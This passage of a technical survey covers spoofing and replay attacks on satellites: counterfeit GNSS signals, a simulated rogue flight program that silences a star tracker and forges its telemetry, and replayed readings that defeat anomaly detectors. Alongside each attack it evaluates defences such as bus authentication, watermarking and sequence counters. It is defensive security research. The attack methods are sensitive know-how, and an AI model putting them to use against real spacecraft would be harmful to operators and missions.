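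To get that fix, the team had to switch off the monitor that rejects implausible solutions and loosen the receiver's signal tracking, partly because of the unusual frequency. The experiment shows that signals from the ground can reach orbit in good enough condition to produce a complete false position, but not that they deceived the satellite, whose own navigation played no part in the false fix. The team was trying to locate spoofers, and used the implausible clock drift to locate the transmitter in Perth to within 68 m.

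### What a wrong clock does to the other channels

Time may matter more than position for a model that reads housekeeping data. John Janeski of the Aerospace Corporation told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the centre's smallest satellites carry GPS receivers mainly to get the time. Flight software attaches that time to readings from non-GNSS sensors.

If one clock stamps every reading and is wrong by a constant amount, the readings still line up with one another but not with anything the software calculates from the date and time, such as the direction of the Sun, the moment the satellite enters Earth's shadow or the satellite's place in its orbit. For example, a satellite that keeps a camera pointed at the ground turns about 0.06 degrees a second. Its star tracker gives its orientation relative to the stars, and the software must calculate where Earth is. A clock error of one second puts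 the calculated direction of Earth off by 0.06 degrees, which is several times the error of a good star tracker. A healthy star tracker and a healthy horizon sensor would then seem to disagree.

A sudden clock correction also distorts the timing of telemetry. If the clock jumps forward by five minutes, a battery channel with one reading a minute appears to have lost several readings, and software that resamples the data will fill the false gap. If the clock jumps backward, the timestamps of new readings overlap those of old ones. A unit that keeps its own clock is unaffected by the jump, so its readings no longer line up with those from other units.

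The battery detector from the earlier examples predicts steady temperatures in sunlight and cooling of 0.25 °C a minute in shadow. Suppose false signals have set its clock five minutes slow. When the satellite enters shadow, the detector keeps predicting a steady temperature for five minutes while the battery cools, so the difference grows to 1.25 °C. The average residual passes 0.6 °C on about the fifth reading, and the alarm goes off even though the battery is healthy. After the five minutes, the actual and predicted temperatures fall at the same rate, still 1.25 °C apart, so the alarm stays on.

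A one-minute clock error would produce a difference of 0.25 °C, which would almost never raise the alarm, but a low-orbit satellite travels about 450 km in that time. A slow thermal channel is therefore poor at detecting false time, and an attacker could ruin the satellite's pointing long before the battery detector responded.

Spoofing can also cause errors that outlast the attack. Navigation software normally blends GNSS fixes with a prediction of the orbit, and once it accepts a false fix, the error stays in the blended estimate for some time. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab (2023) relayed reports of this problem in aircraft, where spoofing in the Middle East was corrupting backup inertial systems because the GPS and inertial units didn't check each other. An orbit is far more predictable than a flight path, which should help a satellite, but only if the software checks each new fix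 against the predicted orbit before blending it in.

### Counterfeit signals recorded in orbit

The best-studied early case comes from a receiver on the International Space Station. In *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring*, Murrian, Narula and colleagues (2020) analysed its data from March 2017 to June 2020. They found signals over the eastern Mediterranean that carried the codes of nearly all 32 GPS satellites but came from one transmitter on the coast of Syria. The transmitter's estimated location coincided with a Russian-operated air base.

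The false signals resembled GPS closely enough for a software receiver to track them, but they carried no navigation data, which tells a receiver where the GPS satellites are. Murrian and colleagues concluded that the signals were useless for spoofing but worked as potent jamming. Most of the real signals remained trackable because they differed from the false ones in timing and frequency, so a receiver could still calculate the correct position.

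A receiver that has just been switched on has much less protection. It has no estimate yet of the time, its own position or the positions of the navigation satellites, so it can't distinguish genuine signals from plausible counterfeits. Murrian and colleagues calculated that denying service to such a receiver takes over 1,500 times less power with convincing counterfeits than with noise shaped like GPS signals. The receiver may output no position, or it may output the false one. Some small satellites switch their receivers off to save power, and a reboot after a fault can have the same effect. These satellites would be most at risk when their receivers start up over a contested region.

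Since 2023, complete spoofing signals have reached low orbit too. Researchers at UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab used data from satellites passing over Iran to locate a spoofer on the eastern edge of Tehran. In the lab's *Israel GPS spoofing for Defense also affecting civilian planes* (2024), its head, Todd Humphreys, describes tracing other false signals the same way to an Israeli air base. GPS World identifies the base as Ein Shemer and reports that the researchers were "highly confident" and confirmed the result with measurements on the ground. The known victims were aircraft. According to the lab's *GPS spoofing affecting civil aviation* (2024), pilots first reported navigation systems "overtaken by fake GPS signals" in August 2023.

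This is evidence that satellites receive counterfeit signals, but it doesn't document any satellite accepting a false position. Measurements of weak GPS reception don't document one either. The headline of *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'* refers to tampering, but Pulsar-0's figures describe degraded signals. 24tv.ua reports that DTU's researchers found spacecraft that temporarily lost accurate position data over Europe, which jamming alone would explain. Operators' silence isn't very reassuring, though. Kian Bostani Nezhad of DTU told the outlet that operators probably know about the interference, because their own satellites record it, but seldom discuss it in public.

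### Authenticated signals and upward-facing antennas

Civilian GNSS signals follow published formats, so anyone can imitate them. To counter this, Galileo's open service has let receivers authenticate its navigation data since July 2025. Each satellite adds a short cryptographic tag to the data and releases the key for that tag a little later. A receiver stores the data and checks the tag once the key arrives. An attacker can't produce a valid tag before the key is released, and by then it is too late to use the key.

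A receiver can judge what is "too late" only if it already knows the time to within roughly half a minute. A clock that drifts by one part in a million takes almost a year to be off by that much, so a running satellite meets this condition easily. A satellite whose clock has reset to zero does not, which is the start-up weakness that Murrian and colleagues described. The tags cover the data in the signal but not its arrival time, so an attacker may still be able to record signals and pass them on late.

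Authentication works only if the receiver supports it, and satellites already in orbit may have no way to add that support. Receivers that use only civilian GPS have no equivalent service. Military GPS signals are encrypted, which prevents forgery by anyone without the key, but most civilian and commercial missions can't use them.

Cheaper protections include the upward-facing antennas and orbit predictions that also help against jamming. Clements and colleagues add that a receiver using several GNSS systems can keep working if the attacker imitates only one. The software can also check each new position fix against the predicted orbit. An attacker would do best to shift the reported position slowly ahead of or behind the satellite's true place on its orbit, because drag from the thin air at that height has a similar effect and is hard to predict.

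### Deceiving sensors with light

Attitude sensors, which measure the direction a spacecraft is facing, use light instead of radio. A simple sun sensor compares the currents from several light-sensitive cells, so extra light on one cell shifts the calculated direction of the Sun. *Sun sensor calibration algorithms* (2025), a survey of methods for correcting these instruments, considers whether an attacker could cause this shift with a powerful laser. It reports that researchers have spoofed analogue light sensors, but that few have studied the digital sun sensors many spacecraft use, and that the attack remains hard over long distances in space.

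The laser has to be bright enough to compete with sunlight, which delivers about 1.4 kW per square metre in orbit. A beam from the ground that had spread to ten metres across at the satellite would have to deliver more than 100 kW there to match sunlight, while following a target that crosses the sky in minutes. Filters that pass only certain colours would make this harder still, and the survey lists them among the possible defences, along with monitors for unusual readings.

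Public demonstrations of spoofing against star trackers and horizon sensors are hard to find. Blinding a star tracker is probably much easier than deceiving it, because the instrument compares the pattern of stars in its view with a catalogue. A forger would need to produce many points of light at the right angles from one another, and a single laser adds only one bright spot. In the fault that Koch and colleagues studied, cold upper air misled a satellite's horizon sensor, but an attacker would have to imitate an atmospheric change across a large part of the sensor's view.

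### Attacks on terminals and on downlinked images

The phrase "satellite spoofing" also covers attacks that do not affect a spacecraft's sensors. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (Lin, Abney and colleagues, 2024) divides a space system into segments, including satellites, ground stations, radio links and users' equipment. The cyberattack on the company Viasat just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 hit modems and routers in the user segment and cut off internet service without directly targeting a satellite.

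*Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) compares two spoofing experiments. Both targeted signals received on the ground, though they could be mistaken for tests of a satellite's onboard systems. In one, a researcher ran 63 live GPS spoofing tests on Starlink customers' ground terminals and found them robust because they cross-check signals from several satellites. This result doesn't carry over to Starlink's satellites. In the other, researchers overpowered the radio link from an Earth-observation satellite and inserted images of nonexistent wildfires. The false images would mislead an analyst or a model on the ground, but they wouldn't affect the satellite's cameras or any onboard model that reads them.

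### A rogue star tracker in NASA's simulator

Vanlyssel and colleagues studied false data that originates inside the satellite. They used NOS3, a NASA simulator that runs real flight software with simulated satellite hardware. The flight software was cFS, an open-source NASA system used on many missions. A program called COSMOS served as the ground station, sending commands and decoding telemetry.

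The team wrote a flight program, SOLO, to represent an extra unit bought from an outside supplier, such as a camera or a health monitor. SOLO did its ordinary job but also contained dormant code to impersonate the star tracker. A star tracker reports the satellite's orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes a rotation.

The attacker in this scenario was either an insider at a supplier or someone who altered the unit before it reached the satellite's builder. The attacker also needed to know in detail how the star tracker's messages are identified and laid out, how often the satellite requests them, and what a believable orientation looks like at each point in the orbit. Much of this is not very secret, because suppliers receive interface documents so that their units will fit, and anyone can read the cFS source code.

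SOLO stayed inactive for a set period after start-up so that tests before launch would show only normal behaviour. It subscribed to the star tracker's commands on the software bus, as any program on the bus could. When operators sent a command to enable the star tracker, SOLO sent one to disable it, then began publishing orientation packets under the star tracker's identifier. Ground commands to enable or disable the star tracker appeared to work because SOLO started and stopped its own packets to match.

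It also forged the housekeeping data, which showed the star tracker as enabled while the real one was off. Operators had no other way to see the device's state.

The forged packets came once a second, in reply to the same requests that the scheduler sends to the real star tracker, and the team observed no extra delay. The radio program forwarded them unchanged, and COSMOS decoded them as genuine star tracker data. The team's illustration shows 24 of them on the operator's screen with valid headers and times. The build and integration tests had produced no warnings.

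This was replacement mode, in which the forger silences the real device and becomes the only source. SOLO also has a bias mode, which leaves the real star tracker running and publishes slightly wrong values alongside it. Vanlyssel and colleagues tried small, believable errors but focused on replacement because it was the more serious threat.

The ground logs couldn't have exposed the spoofing afterwards. COSMOS records the commands that operators send and the telemetry that comes down, but not commands passed between onboard programs, so the logs don't include the command that disabled the real star tracker. COSMOS also doesn't record which program produced a packet. The archive therefore holds false orientations labelled as the star tracker's, and anyone who later uses it to train a model could include them in the training data.

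Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no confirmed case in orbit. Their closest precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing operators normal readings.

### Why format and timing passed for identity

The cFS software bus delivers messages by identifier. A program that needs the satellite's orientation subscribes to the identifier for star tracker data and receives whatever any program publishes under it. The bus checks that a message has a valid form but has no record of which programs are entitled to send it.

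There are good engineering reasons for this. Programs don't have to know about one another, so a team can swap a real star tracker for a simulated one, or for a different model, without changing the software that uses its data. The design also dates from the practice of having one organisation vet everything on board before launch. If every program is trustworthy, a correctly labelled message must come from the right program, so checking the label is enough.

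That assumption fails when parts come from outside suppliers. Vanlyssel and colleagues write that suppliers of small-satellite parts typically deliver finished programs without the source code, so the builder can test what a unit does but can't inspect the code behind it. SOLO passed the tests because it behaved correctly while they ran.

Timing added no real check either, because the scheduler broadcasts its requests on the bus and any subscriber can answer on time. Like the bus, the COSMOS ground software checked only that the packets had the right structure. It could not verify that the satellite was actually facing the direction they reported.

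### What a detector might have noticed

Vanlyssel and colleagues expect existing anomaly detectors to miss an attack like SOLO's, but this is an inference because they didn't test a learned detector against it. They argue that researchers build and test detectors on random faults, and that a forger can keep false data from resembling one. That's reasonable, but the experiment left clues that a detector might have used.

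In bias mode, both programs publish an orientation once a second under the same identifier, so subscribers receive messages at twice the normal rate, which a simple counter would detect. True and false orientations also alternate, which produces a zigzag if the error is large.

Smoothing can hide the zigzag. For example, suppose a forger on the battery channel adds one false temperature for every real one, always too high by the same amount, and the detector averages the last five residuals as before. At most three of the five are false, so, ignoring normal noise, the average reaches the 0.6 °C threshold only if the false readings are at least 1 °C too high. If the forger had replaced the sensor completely, an error of 0.6 °C would be enough. A heater control program that acts on the latest value it received might still act on the full error every time.

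Replacement mode keeps the rate normal and gives the forger control of every reading. For the battery, a program that published the expected temperature with a little noise would keep the residual low for as long as it ran. In the earlier flooded-bus example, the fault became detectable a minute or two after the real readings returned. Here the real readings never return, so a detector that watches only this channel cannot find the fault.

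However, most detectors monitor several channels, and it is harder to forge one that stays consistent with the others. A disabled star tracker would probably draw less current, which might show in the satellite's power readings. The forged orientation would also have to agree with the gyroscopes and the sun sensor whenever the satellite turned. No one has tested whether a trained model would detect such inconsistencies, how large they would have to be, or how many false alarms it would raise.

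The effect on the satellite is also untested. The abstract of *Silent Subversion* says the attack undermines both the onboard software that estimates the satellite's state and the operators' view. The results establish only the effect on the operators' view. They show false packets on the bus, where other programs could read them, but include no measurement of how the satellite's estimated orientation or its pointing changed. Vanlyssel and colleagues say they didn't determine how large an error an attacker would need to change a control outcome, and they leave that to tests that include real hardware.

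The study was also done entirely in a simulator, with no flight hardware. SOLO impersonated only one sensor, so the claim that the method would work for GNSS receivers or health monitors is plausible but unproven. The attacker had insider access and a thorough knowledge of the interfaces, and the study does not estimate how often a real attacker would have both.

### Authenticating the bus and restricting who may publish

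An authenticated bus would ask each program to prove its identity. The sender combines the message $m$ with a secret key $k$ to calculate a short tag,

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m),$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code. A recipient that holds the same key recalculates the tag and discards the message if the two differ. SOLO could copy the star tracker's identifier and layout, but without the key it couldn't produce a valid tag.

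Only one sender and its recipients must have each key, because if the whole satellite shares a single key, SOLO has it too. Separate keys help only if programs can't read one another's memory, and on many small satellites the flight programs all share one memory space. A malicious program there could read the star tracker's key and use it to sign forgeries. Protection then also requires a processor and operating system that keep each program's memory separate.

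A simpler rule is for the bus to hold a list of which programs may publish each message. Only the star tracker's own program could publish orientations, and only the command program could send the instruction that disables the star tracker. SOLO could then do neither. Vanlyssel and colleagues consider the lack of such restrictions the most important weakness they exploited. Checking a list takes far less computing than cryptography, but it too depends on keeping programs separate, since the bus must reliably identify which program is calling it.

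Neither measure helps if the star tracker itself sends false data, because its messages would still carry valid tags and come from the permitted program.

Vanlyssel and colleagues matched their attack to six countermeasures in SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and ways to resist them. They proposed how each might work in cFS or NOS3 but built none. The last column of the table below applies each countermeasure to SOLO.

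| SPARTA countermeasure | Form proposed by Vanlyssel and colleagues | Likely effect on the rogue star tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The bus verifies a cryptographic tag on each message | Blocks the forged packets if SOLO can't obtain the key |
| Encryption of onboard messages | Programs encrypt their telemetry on the bus | Could stop SOLO reading the command that activates it, if encryption covers commands too |
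| Onboard intrusion detection | A monitoring program flags odd message rates and command sequences | Could notice a "disable" command that no operator sent |
| Robust fault management | Several sensors must agree before the satellite enters safe mode | Stops one false sensor triggering safe mode, but leaves the false data in place |
| Cyber-safe mode | The satellite runs only a small set of trusted programs | Removes SOLO if it is outside that set, once something has detected the attack |
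| Model-based verification | Software compares reported values with the physics of the mission | Could expose an impossible orientation; small errors may pass |

Intrusion detection looks like the most practical defense against this attack. SOLO had to send a command over the bus to silence the real star tracker, and a monitor that compared commands received from the ground with commands seen on the bus would detect the extra one. The monitor would need no cryptography and no model of the satellite's motion. An attacker who knew about it could use bias mode instead, which sends no such command but doubles the message rate.

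The study reports no measurements of the overhead these defences would add. The tags are small. A quaternion stored as four eight-byte numbers takes 32 bytes, and a typical tag would add 16. One such message a second is a light load, but a satellite's bus carries many messages, some in fast control loops where a late value is nearly as bad as a wrong one. Someone must also install the keys, protect them and replace them when a unit changes, and a mistake could make a healthy sensor's data unreadable in orbit. For a small team on a tight schedule, that risk may seem larger than the risk of a malicious supplier. Vanlyssel and colleagues suggest doing the more demanding physics checks on the ground, which saves power on the satellite, but an onboard model would then keep using the false values until the next contact.

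## Replayed and stale telemetry

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine sensor readings and later presents them as current. The false data therefore have realistic values and noise, even if the attacker knows nothing about the spacecraft's physics. By contrast, an attacker who forges star tracker readings has to know what orientation would be believable at each moment.

This is a hard case for an anomaly detector, because a recording of a healthy spacecraft is healthy telemetry. Only the date is wrong.

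### A hot battery that reads 20 °C

The battery detector from the earlier examples gets one reading a minute and raises an alarm when the average size of the last five residuals exceeds 0.6 °C. Normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. Suppose the satellite orbits Earth every 94.6 minutes at a height of 500 km, and the battery normally stays near 20 °C during the hour or so of sunlight on each orbit. A fault then warms the battery by 0.25 °C a minute, from 20 to 35 °C in an hour. With true readings, the alarm goes off after about five minutes, when the battery is just over 21 °C.

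Now suppose a malicious program on the software bus has recorded an earlier orbit. When the fault begins, the program replaces each reading with the one from the same point of that orbit, so the detector receives values near 20 °C for the whole hour. If the recording is $T$ minutes old, the detector calculates

$$y_{t-T}-\hat{y}_t=\underbrace{(y_{t-T}-\hat{y}_{t-T})}_{\text{old residual}}+\underbrace{(\hat{y}_{t-T}-\hat{y}_t)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

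The old residual is small because it came from a healthy battery. The mismatch, the difference between what the detector expected then and what it expects now, is close to zero at the same point in the orbit, so the average residual stays around 0.16 °C. The equation does not include the battery's true temperature, so a lower threshold would cause more false alarms without making the fault easier to find.

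A detector that forecasts only from recent readings is even easier to fool. Once replayed readings fill its window, it makes the same forecasts as it did on the earlier orbit, so the mismatch between forecasts and readings disappears even if the replay is mistimed.

### What can give the replay away

A detector that does know where the satellite is can catch a replay that is out of step with the orbit. The battery cools by 0.25 °C a minute in Earth's shadow, so a recording that runs two and a half minutes late produces a mismatch of about 0.6 °C there, enough to reach the threshold. An attacker who plays one recorded orbit in a loop could cause this delay by accident. Ninety-five one-minute readings last 0.4 minutes longer than the orbit, so the recording falls another 0.4 minutes behind with each loop. After six orbits, or nine and a half hours, the alarm would start to go off in shadow.

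Recent commands can also help reveal a replay. If operators switch on a camera, the extra load might warm the battery by 2 °C, but the replayed readings show no change. A detector that takes commands as input could predict the warming and flag its absence. It could also flag unexplained warming if the camera was on during the recorded orbit but is off now.

A crude replay also repeats the sequence numbers and timestamps in the recorded packets. A careful attacker would copy only the temperatures into fresh packets, but the noise in those temperatures would still repeat. If the thermometer rounds to 0.1 °C, readings from two healthy orbits match exactly at any given minute about 14% of the time, assuming independent noise. The probability of twenty exact matches in a row by chance is about one in $10^{17}$. Software could check for such repeats with little computation, though an attacker could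 defeat the test by adding a small amount of noise.

The best evidence probably comes from channels that the attacker did not replay. A thermometer on the structure beside the battery would warm up. The battery's voltage would also dip less under load, because a lithium-ion cell's internal resistance falls as it warms. Neither change would appear in the telemetry if the attacker replayed those channels as well.

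Finally, ending the replay can expose the attack. If true readings return while the battery is at 35 °C, the detector registers a 15 °C jump and immediately raises the alarm. The attacker must continue the replay until the battery has cooled or secrecy no longer matters.

### Genuine readings that arrive late

Telemetry can be stale without being replayed, such as when a reading freezes after a signal is lost or waits in a queue. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on intrusion detectors in industrial networks that changes the arrival times of observations but not their values, so a check on the values alone would not detect it.

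A constant delay postpones the battery alarm but does not prevent it. If every reading is ten minutes old, the alarm for the warming battery comes after about 15 minutes, at nearly 24 °C. The delay also causes false alarms, much as a wrong clock does, because a healthy battery appears 2.5 °C too warm in shadow.

### When a control system cannot notice a replay

In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), the control theorists Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out the conditions under which a replay attack goes undetected. The attacker they consider doesn't know how the system works, only that its operators expect it to be in a steady state. The abstract in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares the attack to intruders playing back security video while they work undisturbed.

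Their system follows the equations

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+v_k.$$

The state $x_k$ might hold temperatures or angles, $u_k$ is the control input, $y_k$ holds the measurements, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random noise. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy data, predicts the next state and corrects its prediction when a measurement arrives. A matrix $K$ sets the size of the correction, and the controller multiplies the corrected estimate by a matrix $L$ to get $u_k$.

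With $r$ for the vector of residuals and $\Sigma$ for its normal covariance (how much the residuals vary, separately and together), the detector calculates

$$g=r^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

and raises an alarm when $g$ is too large. For a single channel, $g$ is just the squared residual divided by its normal variance. A battery residual of 0.6 °C gives $0.36/0.04=9$. In healthy operation $g$ averages $m$, the number of channels, and the designer sets the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

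If the attacker starts replaying at step 0, the residual becomes

$$r_k=r_{k-T}-C\mathcal{A}^k(\hat{x}_0-\hat{x}_{-T}),\qquad \mathcal{A}=(A+BL)(I-KC).$$

This has the same form as the battery equation. The term $r_{k-T}$ is the old residual, and the rest is the mismatch between the filter's prediction when the replay starts and its prediction when the recording began. The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ determines whether the mismatch lasts. If all its eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1, the mismatch shrinks towards zero and the alarm rate returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. If any eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1, the mismatch generally grows until it triggers the detector.

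For a single temperature with $A+BL=0.8$, $K=0.5$ and $C=1$, $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.4, and an initial mismatch of 1 °C between the filter and the recording falls to 0.06 °C in three readings. A designer could deliberately choose gains that make $\mathcal{A}$ unstable, but the controller would usually perform worse in normal operation.

The result assumes a linear system in a steady state with Gaussian noise. A satellite's temperatures are never steady in low orbit, but they repeat closely enough for an attacker to choose a matching recording. The theorem does not cover neural-network detectors, because nothing guarantees that their errors shrink in this way.

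### Adding a random signal to the controls

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to make the present different from the past in a way that the attacker can't predict. The controller adds a small random signal to its normal output:

$$u_k=u_k^{*}+\Delta u_k,\qquad \Delta u_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,Q).$$

The software knows the value it added, so it includes the expected effect in its prediction. Genuine measurements contain that effect, and the residuals stay small. Replayed measurements contain the effect of an old random signal and lack the current one. The average of $g$ then rises from $m$ to

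$$m+2\,\mathrm{tr}(C^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}C\,H),\qquad H=\mathcal{A}H\mathcal{A}^{\mathsf T}+BQB^{\mathsf T}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the detector misses an echo it expected and finds another that it didn't.

If random variations in the battery heater shift the next reading by a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and don't affect later readings, replay triples the variance of the residual, from 0.04 to 0.12, and raises the average of $g$ from 1 to 3. One reading is weak evidence, but the detector can sum $g$ over 20 readings. With a threshold that allows one false alarm in a thousand such sums, it would detect the replay about 77% of the time after 20 minutes. If the variations were half as large, it would detect the replay only about 7% of the time.

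The price is worse control. If the designer measures performance as the long-run average of $x^{\mathsf T}Wx+u^{\mathsf T}Ru$, where $W$ penalises departures from the target and $R$ penalises effort, the random signal adds

$$\Delta J=\mathrm{tr}[(R+B^{\mathsf T}SB)Q],$$

where $S$ is a matrix from the calculation of the best controller. Both this cost and the rise in $g$ grow in proportion to $Q$, so doubling the power of the added signal doubles the two together. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, treat the choice of signal as an optimisation between control and detection, and include systems whose parameters the designer doesn't know.

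The method could have substantial drawbacks on a small satellite. Moving a half-kilogram battery by 0.2 °C in a minute takes about 1.5 W, a noticeable share of a CubeSat's power. Random torques on the reaction wheels would shake the camera. The method also needs an actuator that affects the channel being checked, so it would not work for a thermometer with no heater nearby.

Detection also depends on keeping the heater commands secret. A malicious program that can read them on the bus and knows how the battery responds could add the expected response to its recording. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* re-examines an existing scheme against a new type of attacker, finds limitations and proposes using several random signals. It tests this proposal only in numerical simulations.

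Other researchers avoid disturbing the controls by altering the measurements instead. Electronics at the sensor apply a transformation that changes over time, and the receiver reverses it. A replayed reading carries an outdated transformation, so the receiver decodes it incorrectly. The drawback is that each sensor needs electronics that can apply the transformation.

### Replay against detectors in water systems

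The experiments on learned detectors come mainly from water treatment and distribution. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured a reconstruction detector's recall, the share of anomalous time steps that it flagged. To hide an attack, they replaced the plant's readings with normal ones from the same time of day on an earlier date.

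Replaying every channel reduced recall from 0.60 to 0 on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 channels, and from 0.68 to 0.07 on recordings of 82 channels from WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore. Both tests were offline. The live tests on the testbed used other ways of concealing an attack.

Replaying only some channels had mixed results. On the simulated network, recall was above its original value until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 channels, because the replayed readings contradicted the rest. The paper concludes that replay backfires when the attacker controls fewer than 95% of channels, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* repeats the figure as a general finding. The original paper's other results don't support so broad a rule. On the WADI recordings, replaying a well-chosen set of three or more channels reduced recall. On the simulated network, replaying just the sensors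 attached to one controller reduced recall to 0.36. Which channels the attacker controls seems to matter at least as much as how many, perhaps because sensors on one controller depend mostly on each other.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, ran similar tests on four detectors of other kinds. They also tried a cruder attack than replay, holding each channel at its long-term average.

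| Detector | Data | Original recall | Recall under full replay | Recall under constant values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the pattern of one water-level sensor with its past | Recorded from a physical testbed | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Checks rules learned from 43 channels | Simulated | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Forecasts one pressure sensor | Simulated | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Classifies pairs of readings from three sensors | Simulated | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

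The result for constant values is more surprising, since no working plant would produce them. The forecasting detector correctly predicted that constant values would stay constant. The rule-based detector mostly checked what should follow an event such as a pump switching on, so it had almost no rules to check when nothing appeared to happen. Replay or constant values on just four of its 43 channels also cut its recall to 0.01.

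The classifier resisted constant values because it used three sensors together and compared readings 100 steps apart. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it on one sensor at a time, every attack succeeded. When they kept all three sensors but removed the comparison over time, constant values defeated it. Full replay defeated even the original classifier because it preserved the relationships between sensors and over time. Replaying two of the three sensors left recall at 0.77.

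These detectors did not perform equally well even before they were attacked. The forecaster already missed 72% of anomalous time steps. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild it and the rule-based detector from published descriptions, and they couldn't reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on two of its datasets. They later extended the work in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2023).

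### What carries over to spacecraft

A literature search found no experiment that replays spacecraft telemetry to a learned detector. The annotated recordings in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) would be enough for one, but *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* uses them to test fault detection, not resistance to replay. A researcher could overwrite a faulty stretch of each recording with a healthy stretch from the same recording and rerun the detectors.

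*Open Sky, Open Threats* (2025) studies replay attacks in a laboratory emulation of the radio links of NASA's Orion capsule during launch and re-entry. The attacker retransmits captured signals. The paper reports a degraded signal with more bit errors, which is closer to jamming than to a detector accepting old readings as current.

The weakness of detectors that watch one channel at a time probably does carry over. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) describes a NASA system that monitored over 700 channels on the ground. The system did not model the dependencies between channels, and its models' inputs included which part of the spacecraft had received a command but not what the command was. If an attacker replayed one channel, such a system would have little evidence of it. Later detectors that read several channels together should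 do better, as the three-sensor classifier did.

The recall figures and the 95% rule don't carry over to spacecraft, because both depend on how closely a particular system's channels are linked. Replay may be easier in orbit than in a water network. A water network's readings roughly repeat once a day, while a low-orbit satellite completes about 15 orbits a day, each of which gives an attacker a similar recording. But replay may also be easier to detect, because the flight computer has precise data on the orbit and the command schedule, while a water company can't schedule its customers' water use.

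In the water experiments, the attacker changed readings on their way from the plant's controllers to the monitoring system, so the controllers still had true data. On a satellite, however, a replay on the software bus could reach both the heater control and the detector, and the heater control would then respond to a temperature from an earlier orbit.

Shigol and colleagues rate replay attacks as highly relevant to command and control but of low or no relevance to telemetry analysis. The results from water systems suggest that the telemetry rating is too low for an attacker who already has access to the bus.

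### Rebroadcast navigation signals

Replay can also happen outside the spacecraft. An attacker can receive genuine GNSS signals and retransmit them, a technique known as meaconing. The attacker does not need to forge a signal, so encrypted military signals are also vulnerable.

Suppose the attacker's antenna is at position $\mathbf{r}_a$, the equipment adds a delay $\tau$, and the transmitter is a distance $d$ from the satellite. The satellite's receiver measures

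$$\rho_n=\lVert\mathbf{s}_n-\mathbf{r}_a\rVert+d+c(b+\tau)$$

for navigation satellite $n$, with $\mathbf{s}_n$, $b$ and $c$ as in the earlier equation for GNSS distances. The extra terms $d$ and $c\tau$ are the same for every signal, so they shift only the calculated time. The receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna and a time that is late by $\tau+d/c$. For a transmitter on the ground and a satellite at 500 km, $d/c$ is between about 2 and 9 milliseconds.

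This is why the receiver in Clements and colleagues' experiment calculated its position as a roof in Texas. To make a receiver calculate a believable position in orbit, the attacker would have to separate the signals and delay each one by a different amount, which takes much more equipment.

Galileo's authentication stops a running receiver from accepting a recording made an orbit earlier. An immediate rebroadcast still passes, because its delay of a few milliseconds is well within the half-minute or so that the check allows.

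### Replayed commands

An attacker can also record a command on its way up to the spacecraft and send it again. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, since the attacker doesn't need to understand the message. If the battery heater switched on after a transmission, resending that transmission may switch the heater on again.

If an attacker replays a heater command and the spacecraft accepts it, the telemetry that follows is accurate. The battery warms up, so a detector that uses only temperature may raise the alarm. A detector that also uses recent commands may not, because warming is the expected result of a heater command. Operators can more easily detect the replay because they can compare the number of commands the spacecraft reports accepting with the number they sent.

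### Counters and authentication on the radio link

CCSDS, the committee through which space agencies agree on data formats, has a radio-link protocol called Space Data Link Security. ESA's catalogue of attacks on space systems lists the protocol's sequence numbers as a defence against replayed commands and telemetry. The protocol also adds a security header and trailer to the data, according to ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016). Fischer, Aguilar-Sanchez and colleagues describe it as providing confidentiality and integrity for telemetry and command links.

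The sender gives each frame (the unit of data on the link) a number $n$ that always increases. With a secret key $k$, it then calculates the same kind of tag as on an authenticated bus, but over the number and the message $m$ together:

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(n\,\Vert\,m).$$

Besides the tag, the receiver checks that

$$n_{\text{last}}<n\le n_{\text{last}}+W,$$

where $n_{\text{last}}$ is the last number it accepted and $W$ is a window that allows for lost frames. If the last number was 4,120 and the window is 50, the receiver accepts 4,121 to 4,170. A recording of frame 3,900 fails because its number is too old. The attacker can't change the number to 4,121, because the tag would no longer match.

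Protection against replay requires both a counter and an authentication tag made with a secret key. Spacecraft command frames already carry a counter for detecting lost frames, but without the tag anyone can write the next number. A tag without a counter proves who sent a message but not when, so a recorded copy of the message stays valid.

If a spacecraft loses $n_{\text{last}}$ when it reboots and restarts from zero with the same key, it can accept old recordings again. The same problem arises when the counter reaches its maximum and wraps around to zero, so the key has to change before then. At ten frames a second, a 16-bit counter lasts less than two hours, while a 32-bit counter lasts over 13 years.

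A sequence number also shows the order of frames but not their age. An attacker could jam frame 4,121 while recording it, then deliver the recording an hour later. If no newer frame has arrived, the receiver will accept it. A command that must not run late therefore needs an expiry time inside the authenticated message.

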